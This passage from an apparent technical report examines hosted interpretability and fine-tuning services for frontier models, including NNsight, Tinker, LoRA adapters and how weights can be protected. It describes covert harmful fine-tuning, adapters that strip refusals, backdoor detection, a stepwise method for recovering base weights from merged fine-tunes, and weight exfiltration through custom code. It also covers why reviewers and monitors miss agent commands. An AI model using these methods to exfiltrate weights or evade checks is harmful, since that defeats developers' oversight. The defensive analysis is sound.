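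The service has grown too. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20B and an image generator among the available models, and lets researchers load others on demand, including mid-training checkpoints. NDIF's *NNsight* page also mentions DeepSeek-R1 models and offers free API keys. The hardware is part of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, and NDIF's *The Fabric* limits access to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Workbench, a browser interface for people who don't want to write code, has been available since October 2025.

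The largest model NDIF lists by size has 405 billion weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also an open-weight model, is about seven times as large, so the research gap that NDIF set out to close remains.

### What the server has to check

When researchers send code to a hosted model, the server runs that code alongside the weights. Garçon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own researchers and described in 2021, works this way. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that Garçon lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster, and that each user needs a separate copy of the model because this code could interfere with other people's experiments. Arbitrary code can presumably also read the weights, in which case a Garçon user can do much the same things as someone who loads the checkpoint.

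The original intervention graph is easier to control. It consists of operations from PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write their models, and NNsight supports 217 basic ones. A server can check the graph before running it and reject anything that isn't on an approved list. In October 2025, commenters on Redwood Research's post about Tinker described roughly this kind of check. One had talked to NNsight's engineers, who saw little risk of malicious code because the permitted operations were so simple. The commenter added that this approach still leaves far more to attack than a service that runs no submitted code, and might not be worth it.

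The newer versions complicate the check because the server receives ordinary Python, with loops, conditions and calls to other functions. A general-purpose language is much harder to restrict than a list of 217 operations. That difficulty matters little for a university service with open models, but the 2024 design looks like the better starting point for a developer with secret weights.

Even a perfect check for malicious code wouldn't protect the weights. NDIF has users work with a copy of the shared model's parameters rather than the originals. This stops one user from damaging the model for everyone else, which is all an open model requires, but with a closed model the copy would give a thief the weights. Removing access to the parameters isn't enough either, because a researcher who can write chosen vectors into a linear part of the model and read the outputs can reconstruct that part's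 weights using ordinary operations.

The server also has to keep users' requests separate. At the time of the paper, NDIF ran them one after another on a single loaded model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users, each asking for the output of one random layer on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. That is tolerable for short requests, because 100 single passes on the example model would take about two seconds. If each of the 100 users wanted a 1,000-token answer, the last would wait more than half an hour.

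Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to solve this by putting several users' prompts in one batch and restricting each user's operations to that user's own rows. The library already does this for a single researcher's prompts. But NDIF documents a form of the command that acts on every row in the batch. A shared service would have to confine that command to the caller's rows, or one researcher could read another's experiment.

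### Which methods fit

The common activation-based methods differ in how easily a hosted model can support them.

| Method | What it does | What leaves the server | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a classifier on the activations at a layer | The probe, 20 KB | Good, if the server does the training |
| Steering | Adds a fixed vector at a layer while the model writes | The model's text | Good |
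| Patching | Copies activations from one run into another | A few numbers per run | Good, with many runs per request |
| Gradient attribution | Estimates how much each activation affects the output | A score for each layer and position | Moderate, because it needs a backward pass |
| Sparse autoencoder training | Learns a dictionary from hundreds of millions of activations | Nothing, or a 4 GB autoencoder | Moderate to poor, because researchers keep changing the training code |

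Steering is the easiest to support. The researcher uploads one 20 KB vector, and the server adds it at each token, which takes very little computation compared with the rest of the layer. One commenter who uses vLLM, a popular program for running models in large batches, had never noticed a slowdown from such edits. But like a prefilled answer, a steering vector can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, so a service should require the same approval for steering a dangerous model as for switching off its filters.

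Gradient attribution can replace the 1,200 patching runs with an estimate from three passes. The model runs forward on each prompt, then backward from the output to compute the gradient *g* of the output score with respect to each activation. For each position and layer, the estimated effect of the patch is

(activation on the Colosseum prompt − activation on the Louvre prompt) · *g*.

The estimate can be wrong when the effect isn't close to linear, so researchers usually confirm the largest scores with real patches. The backward pass needs activations that an inference service normally throws away. On the example model, keeping one vector per layer takes 2 MB per token, or 128 GB for a batch of 64 prompts with 1,000 tokens each. A developer would probably run these requests on separate machines from its ordinary inference.

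Autoencoders are the least suited to a hosted service because people are still inventing new kinds. A service can offer one standard training recipe, but testing a different one means running new code next to the activations, which belongs in a weight enclave. None of the five methods needs to read the weights as data, and research that does is a separate problem.

### Closed models

NDIF does not include closed models, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation of their work. They note that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer only black-box access. They think companies could adopt NDIF's design while keeping their weights secret, and urge them to do so.

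The basic mechanism seems right, but a company couldn't install NDIF as it stands. It would have to hide the model's outline and block all access to the parameters, including copies. It would also need to limit saved values, because `.save()` currently accepts whatever the researcher marks. A limit of 100 MB a day would let a researcher export 5,000 activations from the example model, which is plenty for plots and spot checks. At that rate, exporting 240 GB would take more than six years. Several people could do it faster together, so the limit should apply to each project as well as each person.

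### Would one layer be enough?

A simpler service would let researchers read and add to only the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Commenters on Redwood Research's post disagreed about how much work this would cover.

Redwood Research had named interpretability as the main kind of research that needs detailed access to the weights of frontier models. One commenter suspected that adding a few hooks for activations would make the service a lot more complicated and serve only a small subset of the research. Another thought that a significant majority of frontier interpretability would be possible if researchers could store and add residual streams, even at a single layer. A third agreed that this would be enough for most modern work, because the field had moved away from elaborate patching of attention patterns and now dealt almost entirely with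 the residual stream. But a commenter warned that each new method adds complexity, and that several of them together might let users get around the security, for example by writing to and reading from the same part of a model.

The table above partly supports the optimists. Access to one layer is enough for probes, steering and autoencoders if it is the right layer, but not for gradient attribution or for patching, which researchers usually use to find out which layer matters. Some interventions also happen outside the residual stream. In another example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher sets three neurons in a feed-forward block of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie".

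Offering every layer instead of one would make patching possible with little extra computation, since a vector takes up 20 KB whichever layer it comes from, but it would also give a thief more information. The remaining disagreement is about what interpretability researchers mostly do, and the commenters relied on their impressions. One suggested that somebody check how many of the most important techniques would run into trouble. A developer could get a better answer by starting with the simple service and logging the requests it can't serve.

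## Fine-tuning through a training service

The honesty experiment begins by fine-tuning the example model on 10,000 conversations, so the researcher needs a service that can train the model, store the result and use it to answer questions.

### Uploading data or calling small steps

With hosted fine-tuning, the researcher uploads the conversations and chooses a few settings, and the provider runs its own training algorithm. The provider then names the new model, which the researcher can query like any other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning of three GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement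 fine-tuning of o4-mini. Anthropic offered supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud.

Redwood Research thinks training services are great for people who want exactly the provider's algorithm but inflexible for everyone else. Researchers at a frontier developer often want to change the algorithm, so many of them would keep loading the weights.

Tinker, from Thinking Machines, instead exposes a few small operations that the researcher combines into a training algorithm. The training loop runs on the researcher's own computer, which needs no accelerators, and calls Tinker for every model computation. Redwood Research, which had early access, expects researchers to want an interface this flexible even when they could have the weights instead. Tinker became generally available on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

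### What the service trains

As its documentation page Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains, the service does not change the base model. It trains an adapter by a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For each weight matrix W in the model, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B. The rank, r, is the smaller dimension of both A and B, and α is a constant that scales the change. If W is 10,000 × 10,000, it has 100 million weights. At rank 32, A is 32 × 10,000 and B is 10,000 × 32, so together they have 640,000. Across all the matrices of the example model, a rank-32 adapter has 576 million weights, or 0.5% of the model, and takes up 1.15 GB.

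B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. The service never has to build W′. It can multiply the activations by W, multiply them separately by A and then B, and add the results, so one copy of W can work with any number of adapters.

### Supervised fine-tuning, call by call

Suppose the researcher trains on 100 conversations at a time.

1. The script calls `create_lora_training_client` with the name of the base model and a rank of 32. The service creates A and B and keeps them next to its own copy of the model.
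2. The script converts the first 100 conversations into tokens. It gives each token the assistant wrote a weight of 1 and every other token a weight of 0, so that the model learns to write the assistant's part only.
3. The script sends the batch with `forward_backward` and names a loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Here it is cross-entropy, −Σ wₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t and wₜ is that token's weight. The service runs the model, computes the loss and works out the gradients for A and B.
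4. The script calls `optim_step` with a learning rate, which sets how far to move. The service uses the stored gradients to update A and B.
5. The script repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other 99 batches, calling `save_state` now and then so that it can resume after a crash.
6. The script calls `save_weights_and_get_sampling_client`, which freezes the adapter as it stands, and then `sample` to put the 1,000 test questions to the fine-tuned model.

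At 500 tokens each, the conversations come to five million tokens, or about 20 MB. The script gets back the loss and the probability of each token. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page also lists gradients in the results of `forward_backward`. An internal service could avoid returning the gradients, because `optim_step` uses the copy on the server.

### A reinforcement-learning loop

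The same few calls are enough to fine-tune the model when the researcher has no example answers, only a program that checks whether the model admitted a mistake.

| Step | The researcher's machine | The service |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Calls `sample` with 32 questions and asks for 16 answers to each | Writes 512 answers and returns them with the probability of each token |
| Grade | Scores every answer and compares it with the average for that question | |
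| Train | Calls `forward_backward` with the answers, their token probabilities and the graded results | Runs the answers through the current model and computes gradients for A and B |
| Update | Calls `optim_step` | Changes A and B |
| Publish | Calls `save_weights_and_get_sampling_client` | Makes the updated adapter available for the next round |

If 4 of the 16 answers to a question score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The four good answers then get an advantage of +0.75 and the other twelve get −0.25. The experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* push up this objective, summed over the tokens of every answer:

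Σₜ (p_learner / p_sampler) × advantageₜ

Here p_sampler is the probability of the token when the model wrote it, and p_learner is its probability under the adapter now in training. The ratio corrects for any difference between the two. Such differences can make a run collapse. They arise even when the adapters are identical, because sampling and training may round numbers differently. Thinking Machines' *What's new* announces a loss called StableReinforce, still in early testing, that is meant to keep runs stable despite these differences.

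The grading program stays on the researcher's machine. It can be a few lines of Python or call another model. In each round, the machine sends about 256,000 tokens back for training, which total roughly 3 MB with their probabilities and advantages.

### A loss function that stays at home

Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes a way to let researchers train with their own loss functions without running their code next to the model. It works for any loss that depends only on the probabilities the model gives to chosen tokens.

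Suppose the researcher has pairs of answers, one honest and one evasive, and wants the model to prefer the honest one. Let s₁ be the log probability of the honest answer, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and let s₂ be the same for the evasive answer. A standard loss is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The service runs both answers through the model and returns the log probability of each token. On the researcher's own machine, the script computes the loss and its slope with respect to each of those log probabilities. If the model currently assigns the two answers equal probability, the slope is −0.5 for every token of the honest answer and +0.5 for every token of the evasive one. The script sends these slopes to the service, which runs a normal `forward_backward` on a simpler loss, each log probability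 times its slope, summed over all tokens.

This produces exactly the right gradients. If L is the researcher's loss, ℓᵢ are the log probabilities and gᵢ are the slopes ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ gᵢ × ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ

for every adapter weight θ, and the right-hand side is the gradient of the simpler loss. The service needs only the numbers gᵢ, and never sees the formula that produced them.

The extra pass through the model increases the computation by half and can triple the waiting time. Newer versions of Tinker also accept losses that the server runs in a single pass, which is faster but could bring back the problem of researchers' code running alongside the weights. Neither method supports a loss that depends on activations, such as a penalty applied when a probe detects deception.

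### Many adapters on one model

Machines reserved for a private training run, like those reserved for a private evaluation copy, often sit idle. Tinker uses that idle time for other people's work. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that a pool of machines runs `forward_backward` repeatedly in lockstep, and each round, or clock cycle, can include batches for several users' adapters. Researchers can therefore train on small batches without wasting a large machine, though each step takes a full cycle, however small the batch.

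Sharing saves even more memory. Full fine-tuning stores the weights, their gradients and two running averages that the optimiser keeps for every weight, often at four bytes each. For the example model, this takes 1.92 TB, eight times the space the weights need for inference. Ten such runs would need 19 TB. Ten rank-32 adapters at 9 GB each, plus one shared 240 GB model, need about 330 GB.

Adapters also need less arithmetic. For an N × N matrix, running the model takes N² multiplications, passing the gradient back to the previous layer takes another N², and computing the gradient for the matrix itself takes a third N². LoRA replaces the third N² with a much smaller 6Nr for an adapter of rank r. By this count, which Thinking Machines uses, a rank-32 adapter on the example model needs 67% of the computing of full fine-tuning. A custom loss takes 50% more computing because it adds another N²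 to the remaining two.

Sharing accelerators is harder for reinforcement learning, because jobs spend most of their time writing answers and waiting for tools. *MARLaaS* (2026) shows that simple ways of sharing leave accelerators badly underused, especially when the model has to search the web. Its system batches many adapters together while they write answers and keeps the training steps short. *MinT* (2026) presents another Tinker-compatible service, which keeps the base models loaded and moves adapters in and out.

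The drawback is network delay. Redwood Research worries that an interface like Tinker's might be inherently less efficient than a direct script because every step needs a couple of trips between the researcher's machine and the service. The slowdown depends on the length of the step. Three 0.1-second trips add 1% to a 30-second step. They would add 30% to a one-second step, but steps on a large model are rarely that short.

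Badly timed requests can add far more delay than the network trips. A script that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before it calls `optim_step` misses the next cycle and needs three cycles per step, so a 30-second step takes 90 seconds. If the script submits both calls at once, they land in the same cycle. It can still lose a cycle between batches unless it also queues the next batch early. A developer could build this timing into its internal library so researchers don't have to handle it.

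### How adapters compare with full fine-tuning

All of these savings depend on adapters being good enough for research. *LoRA Without Regret* makes the fullest case for them. Thinking Machines published it in September 2025, shortly before launching a service that trains only adapters.

In its supervised experiments, the company trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. It varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried many learning rates for each rank and for full fine-tuning. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first but then fell behind, apparently when they ran out of capacity to store the information in the data.

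Earlier work showed that a network can store about two bits per weight, which gives a rough estimate of that room. Text takes around one bit per token to memorise, so a rank-32 adapter on the example model could hold about a billion tokens. That is about 200 times the five million tokens in the honesty data, though the estimate assumes ideal conditions.

On a 10,000-example subset of the reasoning data, large batches also hurt adapters more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help. Adapters did clearly worse when Thinking Machines attached them only to the attention matrices. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than a feed-forward-only adapter with 240 million. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a researcher who switches to adapters and keeps the old learning rate will get a misleadingly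 poor result.

Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on school-level and competition mathematics. It had expected this because a single score per answer carries very little information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-weight model has three million weights.

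The largest follow-up on supervised fine-tuning mostly agrees. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared adapters with full fine-tuning on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 examples from each of four real customer tasks. Their employer, Baseten, is also a vendor in this market. Full fine-tuning matched or beat the adapters in all 72 comparisons, but the adapters recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. On a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, the two methods came within 0.016 nats of each other, or about 1.6% in the probability of a typical token. They also found that full fine-tuning gains more from model size than adapters do, so the gap could be wider on a frontier model. Nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

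Smaller studies from 2026 are less consistent. In the classification experiments of *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), with 15 runs of each method, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% at spotting unsafe prompts and adapters scored 82.6%. Much of that gap may come from the settings, since a better learning rate improved the adapters by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning by only 0.2.

The results on reinforcement learning conflict more sharply. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on a mathematics contest, using about a third of the accelerator memory. The contest has only 30 problems, so the shortfall is less than one problem. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trained models with scores from other models, full fine-tuning reached 0.330 with the best scoring method, while a rank-32 adapter reached 0.295. The adapter got the same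 0.295 with all three scoring methods, which suggests that something about the adapter limited its performance. The cause may have been its capacity, as the paper proposes, or poorly chosen settings, since the comparison used only one adapter configuration.

A higher rank isn't a safe fix either. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 8B worked about equally well at low ranks but collapsed between ranks 64 and 128. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with a model from the same family and similar mathematics problems. It picked the best learning rate for each rank, whereas *Structure Over Scale* used the same protocol for every rank, with a single random seed. A learning rate that was too high for the larger adapters could therefore explain the collapse.

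For most fine-tuning research at these scales, the evidence favours adapters, as long as someone tunes the learning rate. The evidence is weaker for safety research on side effects. If a developer trains its released models in full and its researchers study adapters, a 2% difference in loss doesn't guarantee that both methods produce the same unwanted behaviours. A team could check a few of its important results with full fine-tuning.

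### What full-weight training would cost

A training service can offer full-weight training as well as adapters. Redwood Research thinks the interface could easily support this, though different people's runs could no longer be batched together. Commercial services already offer full-weight training. In Together AI's *API Reference*, the call that opens a session creates either a LoRA model or a full-weight one, and the training calls are the same for both.

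Full fine-tuning is expensive because it usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as sampling from the same model, by Thinking Machines' estimate. Each run needs those accelerators to itself, because swapping 1.92 TB in and out between users would take longer than most training steps. Fireworks AI, whose service accepts the same client software as Tinker, trains adapters for supported models on a shared pool. Customers who want full-parameter training have to reserve a dedicated trainer and pay for it separately from the machines that do the sampling.

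Reinforcement learning also requires sending the new weights to the sampling machines after every update. Over a link that carries 10 GB a second, sending the example model takes 24 seconds and sending a rank-32 adapter takes about 0.1 seconds. Every saved checkpoint is also another complete model to guard.

A developer could make adapters the default and offer full-weight training sessions on request for some projects, with the weights still on the service's machines. The researcher's script would hardly change. The service would still not support some training research, including work on new optimisers.

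### Tinker today, and use inside developers

Tinker has grown well beyond small models. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists models from Qwen3.5-4B up to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $32 per million tokens, so training it on the honesty data would cost $160, compared with $2.20 for Qwen3-8B. The list also includes Thinking Machines' own Inkling models. The company released the first with its full weights in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

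In June 2026 Thinking Machines retired Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base from Tinker. Its reinforcement-learning results came from these two models, so nobody can use Tinker to repeat the adapter half of those experiments. An internal service would need a firmer rule about keeping old base models.

It would also need to drop the Tinker feature that lets customers download the adapters they train. Such downloads do little harm when anyone can already download the base model.

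There is little public evidence that frontier developers run their own research this way. The closest example is a demonstration in which Thinking Machines had Inkling fine-tune itself through Tinker, Techzine reports. Redwood Research remarks that many people at AI companies already knew that a design this good existed, which is weak evidence that some of them have built one.

### Covert harmful fine-tuning

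A training service will train a model on whatever the researcher sends. In covert harmful fine-tuning, an attacker exploits this by sending innocent-looking data that teaches the model to misbehave. Each example can individually pass a content filter. The finished model can also pass ordinary safety tests, because it misbehaves only in circumstances the attacker knows about.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested whether an AI agent could catch such attacks before anyone used the resulting model. They gave the agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight published kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models. With the best set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. An agent that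 could only run a standard set of harmful questions caught 19.4%.

The 1% figure is shaky because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. If the researchers had allowed no false alarms, the same agent would have caught only 6.2%. Detection is difficult partly because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and the agent sometimes noticed this.

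Even a reliable 1% false-positive rate would be difficult for a busy service to handle. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, 1,000 audits would produce about ten false alarms and a 56% chance of catching the attack. A security team could investigate ten jobs, but it would have to take each one seriously even though nearly all would be legitimate.

Later work looks for evidence inside the model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviour it has learned. On nine covertly fine-tuned models, the true behaviour was among the method's top five guesses 57.8% of the time, and the method caught seven of the nine at least once. All nine models were malicious, so the test could not measure the false alarm rate. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, improved on this with an adapter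 that also uses the training data. It detected all seven implanted hidden behaviours and roughly halved the number of invented reports. *CANARY* (2026) instead compares the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, because harmful training can show up there before it affects any output.

All of these methods need some combination of the original model, the fine-tuned model and the training data, and a training service has all three. Hosted fine-tuning makes the audit easiest, because the provider can read the whole dataset before training begins. With Tinker's design, the data arrives one batch at a time, and in reinforcement learning the scores come from a program the service cannot access. The service should therefore store the numbers attached to each token along with the text, because they determine whether the model learns to write that text or avoid it.

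The audit could happen when a researcher asks to share an adapter outside the project. Until then, the inference service's filters and logs can still cover the fine-tuned model, though a filter may miss harmful text that the model has learned to disguise.

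## Adapters, merged checkpoints and custom training code

The honesty experiment leaves an adapter on the training service's machines. The researcher may want a copy to load into other software, pass to a colleague or keep after the service deletes old runs. Whether the service should release a file depends on how much of the base model it contains. An adapter contains almost none of the base model, while a merged checkpoint contains all of it, because it is a full set of weights with the adapter added in.

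### What an adapter gives away

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a rank-r adapter has r × (m + n) weights. Each layer of the example model has four attention matrices of 10,000 × 10,000 and two feed-forward matrices of 10,000 × 40,000. At rank 32, one layer's adapter therefore has

32 × (4 × 20,000 + 2 × 50,000) = 5.76 million weights,

and 100 layers give the earlier figure of 576 million weights, or 1.15 GB. The size grows in proportion to the rank, so a rank-512 adapter would take up about 18 GB.

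An adapter's weights only correct what the base model computes, so they are nearly useless without it. Under Thinking Machines' export instructions, users load the base model first and then attach the adapter. A thief can't reconstruct the base from an adapter either, because the base has 208 times as many weights as the adapter.

An adapter reveals part of the architecture. The shape of A gives the model's width, and the number of A and B pairs gives the number of layers if the adapter covers every layer.

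An adapter also carries traces of its training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) showed that a simple classifier can identify the subject area of a fine-tune's training data, even for datasets the classifier wasn't trained on. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimated how many examples were used to train adapters for image generators. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen tests of whether a particular record was in the training data.

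Most of this works better for someone who can run the model. The subject classifier did better on the fine-tuned model's activations and text than on statistics of the weights. Six of the tests in *LoRA-Leak* use the original model for comparison. A thief with only the adapter therefore learns less than a colleague with permission to query the fine-tuned model. If the honesty data included private staff conversations, the adapter and the model that uses it would need the same restrictions as the conversations.

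### Adapters that remove safeguards

A 1.15 GB adapter trained to remove refusals can be used by anyone able to attach it to the base model, such as someone who stole the base weights earlier or an insider who uploads the adapter to an inference service that accepts adapters from users. Limits on outgoing bandwidth do little to prevent the theft of a file this small. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes its own limits as a way to slow down and expose the theft of multi-terabyte weights.

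Inspecting an adapter file isn't a reliable check either. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studied small fine-tunes that damage a model's refusals. Deleting the two strongest directions in each adapter matrix can repair the damage, but on Llama-3.1-8B this failed in 14 cases. A detector meant to predict these failures from the adapter's own numbers, calibrated on 75 harmless adapters to allow 5% false alarms, flagged only 3 of the 14. When an attacker deliberately spread the damage over more directions, the repair had no effect.

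Hidden triggers may be easier to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read the trigger from the fine-tuned weights without running the fine-tuned model. The method needs the base model's activations and some clean fine-tunes of the same base, and a training service has both. The main reason for caution is model size. An earlier method, which only classified models as clean or poisoned from their weights, was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing scores 0.5.

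The service should store a cryptographic hash of each adapter it trains and reject any file that doesn't match one. Otherwise a researcher could download an adapter, alter it and upload it again, and the service's training records would no longer describe the model in use. If a project needs to load an adapter from elsewhere, the service should test whether the model still refuses harmful requests with that adapter attached.

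### Merged checkpoints

A merged checkpoint of the example model is an ordinary 240 GB model that runs without any adapter software. Thinking Machines provides a merging tool for Tinker customers, who run it on their own machines with a base model from Hugging Face. A frontier developer's base model isn't on Hugging Face, so the merge would have to happen inside the service. Exporting the merged checkpoint would give the researcher a full set of model weights, which the service is meant to withhold.

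Ordinary research folders mix adapters with merged checkpoints. A set of research files Arthur Conmy published on Hugging Face has 77 artefacts, including both types, and according to its notes, the merged checkpoints include the base model's weights. This did no harm because his base models came from third parties. A similar folder at a frontier developer could hold several complete copies of the developer's best model under names like "honesty-test-3".

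A thief with one merged checkpoint already has a working model that is very close to the base. The thief may still want the exact base, for example because the developer added the safety training through the adapter. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to recover it from several merged fine-tunes of the same model. For each matrix, the method works like this:

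1. Average the fine-tuned versions to get a first guess at the base matrix.
2. Subtract the guess from each version and keep only the r strongest directions of the difference. This is an estimate of that version's adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its version and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The attacker needs no data and never runs the model. The attacker also doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance, because the difference between two fine-tunes has a rank no higher than the sum of their adapters' ranks, and comparing enough pairs determines each adapter's rank. Horwitz and colleagues tried this estimate on hundreds of combinations, and it was right every time.

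In principle, an attacker can recover the original weights from three merged fine-tunes. Suppose three rank-32 adapters change the same 10,000 × 10,000 matrix in unrelated directions. Versions 1 and 2 differ in at most 64 directions, up to 32 from each adapter. Versions 1 and 3 differ in the directions of adapters 1 and 3. The two differences share only the directions of adapter 1, so the attacker can isolate that adapter and subtract it from version 1. Real adapters overlap when they learn from similar data, and rounding adds noise, which may be why the experiments needed more than three fine-tunes.

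The table gives the error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the true base weights, averaged over layers. A drop of 2 means the typical error is ten times smaller.

| Model | Adapter rank | Merged fine-tunes used | Error of a single fine-tune | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (image classifier) | 16 | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 32 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
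| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 64 | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on preference data | 64 | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

For the Mistral model trained on conversations, recovery reduced the typical error per weight from about 46 millionths to about 6 billionths. Rounding to the usual two-byte format changes most weights by more than that, so the attacker could probably recover most of the original weights exactly by rounding. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes came from a public marketplace, so the attack doesn't depend on adapters that the researchers made for it.

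None of these models is near the frontier in size, but a wider model may be easier to attack because a given rank covers a smaller share of its possible directions. With the number of fine-tunes held fixed, recovery of the vision model was good at rank 16 and much worse at rank 32. Rank 32 covers about 4% of the possible directions in that model, which has a width of 768, and 0.3% in the example model.

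The attack recovers only the model that all the fine-tunes started from. If a developer completes its safety training first and makes every adapter from the resulting model, the attacker gets that model and not the version from before safety training. Horwitz and colleagues left fully fine-tuned models to future work, and in 2024 they knew of no defence.

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, propose a defence for models that run on customers' own devices. It strips the four strongest directions out of each base matrix, which leaves a model that produces nonsense, and moves them into adapters for authorised users. Protected hardware holds the part of each adapter needed to restore the model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the recovery attack still failed with a large collection of adapters, but the defence protected the model's capabilities less well than its exact weights. An attacker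 who fine-tuned the stripped model on 100,000 examples raised its score for matching images to captions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original model.

Other schemes for releasing disguised weights have done worse. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) recovered most of the weights hidden by one scheme, for at most $0.22 of computing per model tested. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) defeated schemes that multiply the fine-tuned weights by a secret matrix. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that an attacker can compare the disguised weights with the public base model, work out how to reverse the transformation, and apply that to the whole file. This wouldn't work directly against a closed model, whose base isn't public, but a developer still has little reason to rely on disguise when it doesn't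 need to release the file. A service can run the base and the adapter separately. If one fine-tuned model is used enough that merging would save time, the service can merge in memory without writing the merged weights to a file.

### Custom training code

A researcher may also want to send code to the service, because it doesn't offer the training step that the experiment needs.

Custom training code that runs on the researcher's machine can use only what the service returns. That is enough for Tinker's custom losses but not for a loss that depends on activations. For a batch of 50,000 tokens, the activations at one layer of the example model are 1 GB, which would have to leave the service at every step. Work on new optimisers needs the gradients and weights themselves.

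The alternative is to run the code on the server. An ordinary Python function that runs in the same process as the model can read the weights and hide them in whatever the service returns. If the service returns one four-byte number per token, a batch carries 200 KB, and copying out the example model's weights would take 1.2 million batches. At 30 seconds per batch, one job would take more than a year, but 100 jobs at once would take about four days.

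Downloadable adapters make it much easier for custom training code to leak the base model. If the code can write to the adapter, each download can carry 1.15 GB of the base model, and 209 downloads can carry all of it. Ahn and colleagues deliberately put pieces of the base model into adapters, then rotate the numbers so that a simple check of the structure can't distinguish these adapters from normal ones. A service that runs researchers' code on its servers should therefore not let researchers download adapters.

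A service can contain server-side code by accepting only operations on an approved list. The researcher describes the loss as a combination of these operations, much like NNsight's original intervention graphs, and the service passes in activations and probabilities but never the weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is even stricter with Nova, Amazon's family of proprietary models. Customers choose a recipe, which AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* describes as a settings file for the training job. An approved list is easy to enforce but fails when an experiment needs an operation that isn't on it.

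A second person can instead review the code and sign it, and the server then runs only that exact version. This allows any kind of experiment, but reviewers get tired, and review is slow for someone who changes the loss function twenty times a day. Anthropic's February report gives some evidence from a related setting, where staff approve commands written by its coding agent. The company thinks this review is weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop being careful. Anthropic also runs an automatic monitor that compares what a code change is meant to do with what it does. The monitor works on the main codebase, however, and Anthropic notes that research code enters it less consistently than infrastructure code does. Such a monitor would miss code like experimental loss functions.

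A sandbox runs the researcher's code in a separate process with no network or storage access. The model's process sends it the activations for one batch and receives a loss and its gradients. The weights never enter the sandbox. Copying 1 GB per step between processes on the same machine adds little overhead, and the researcher can write any Python the experiment needs. The code can still leak information from the activations, so the service has to limit what it returns.

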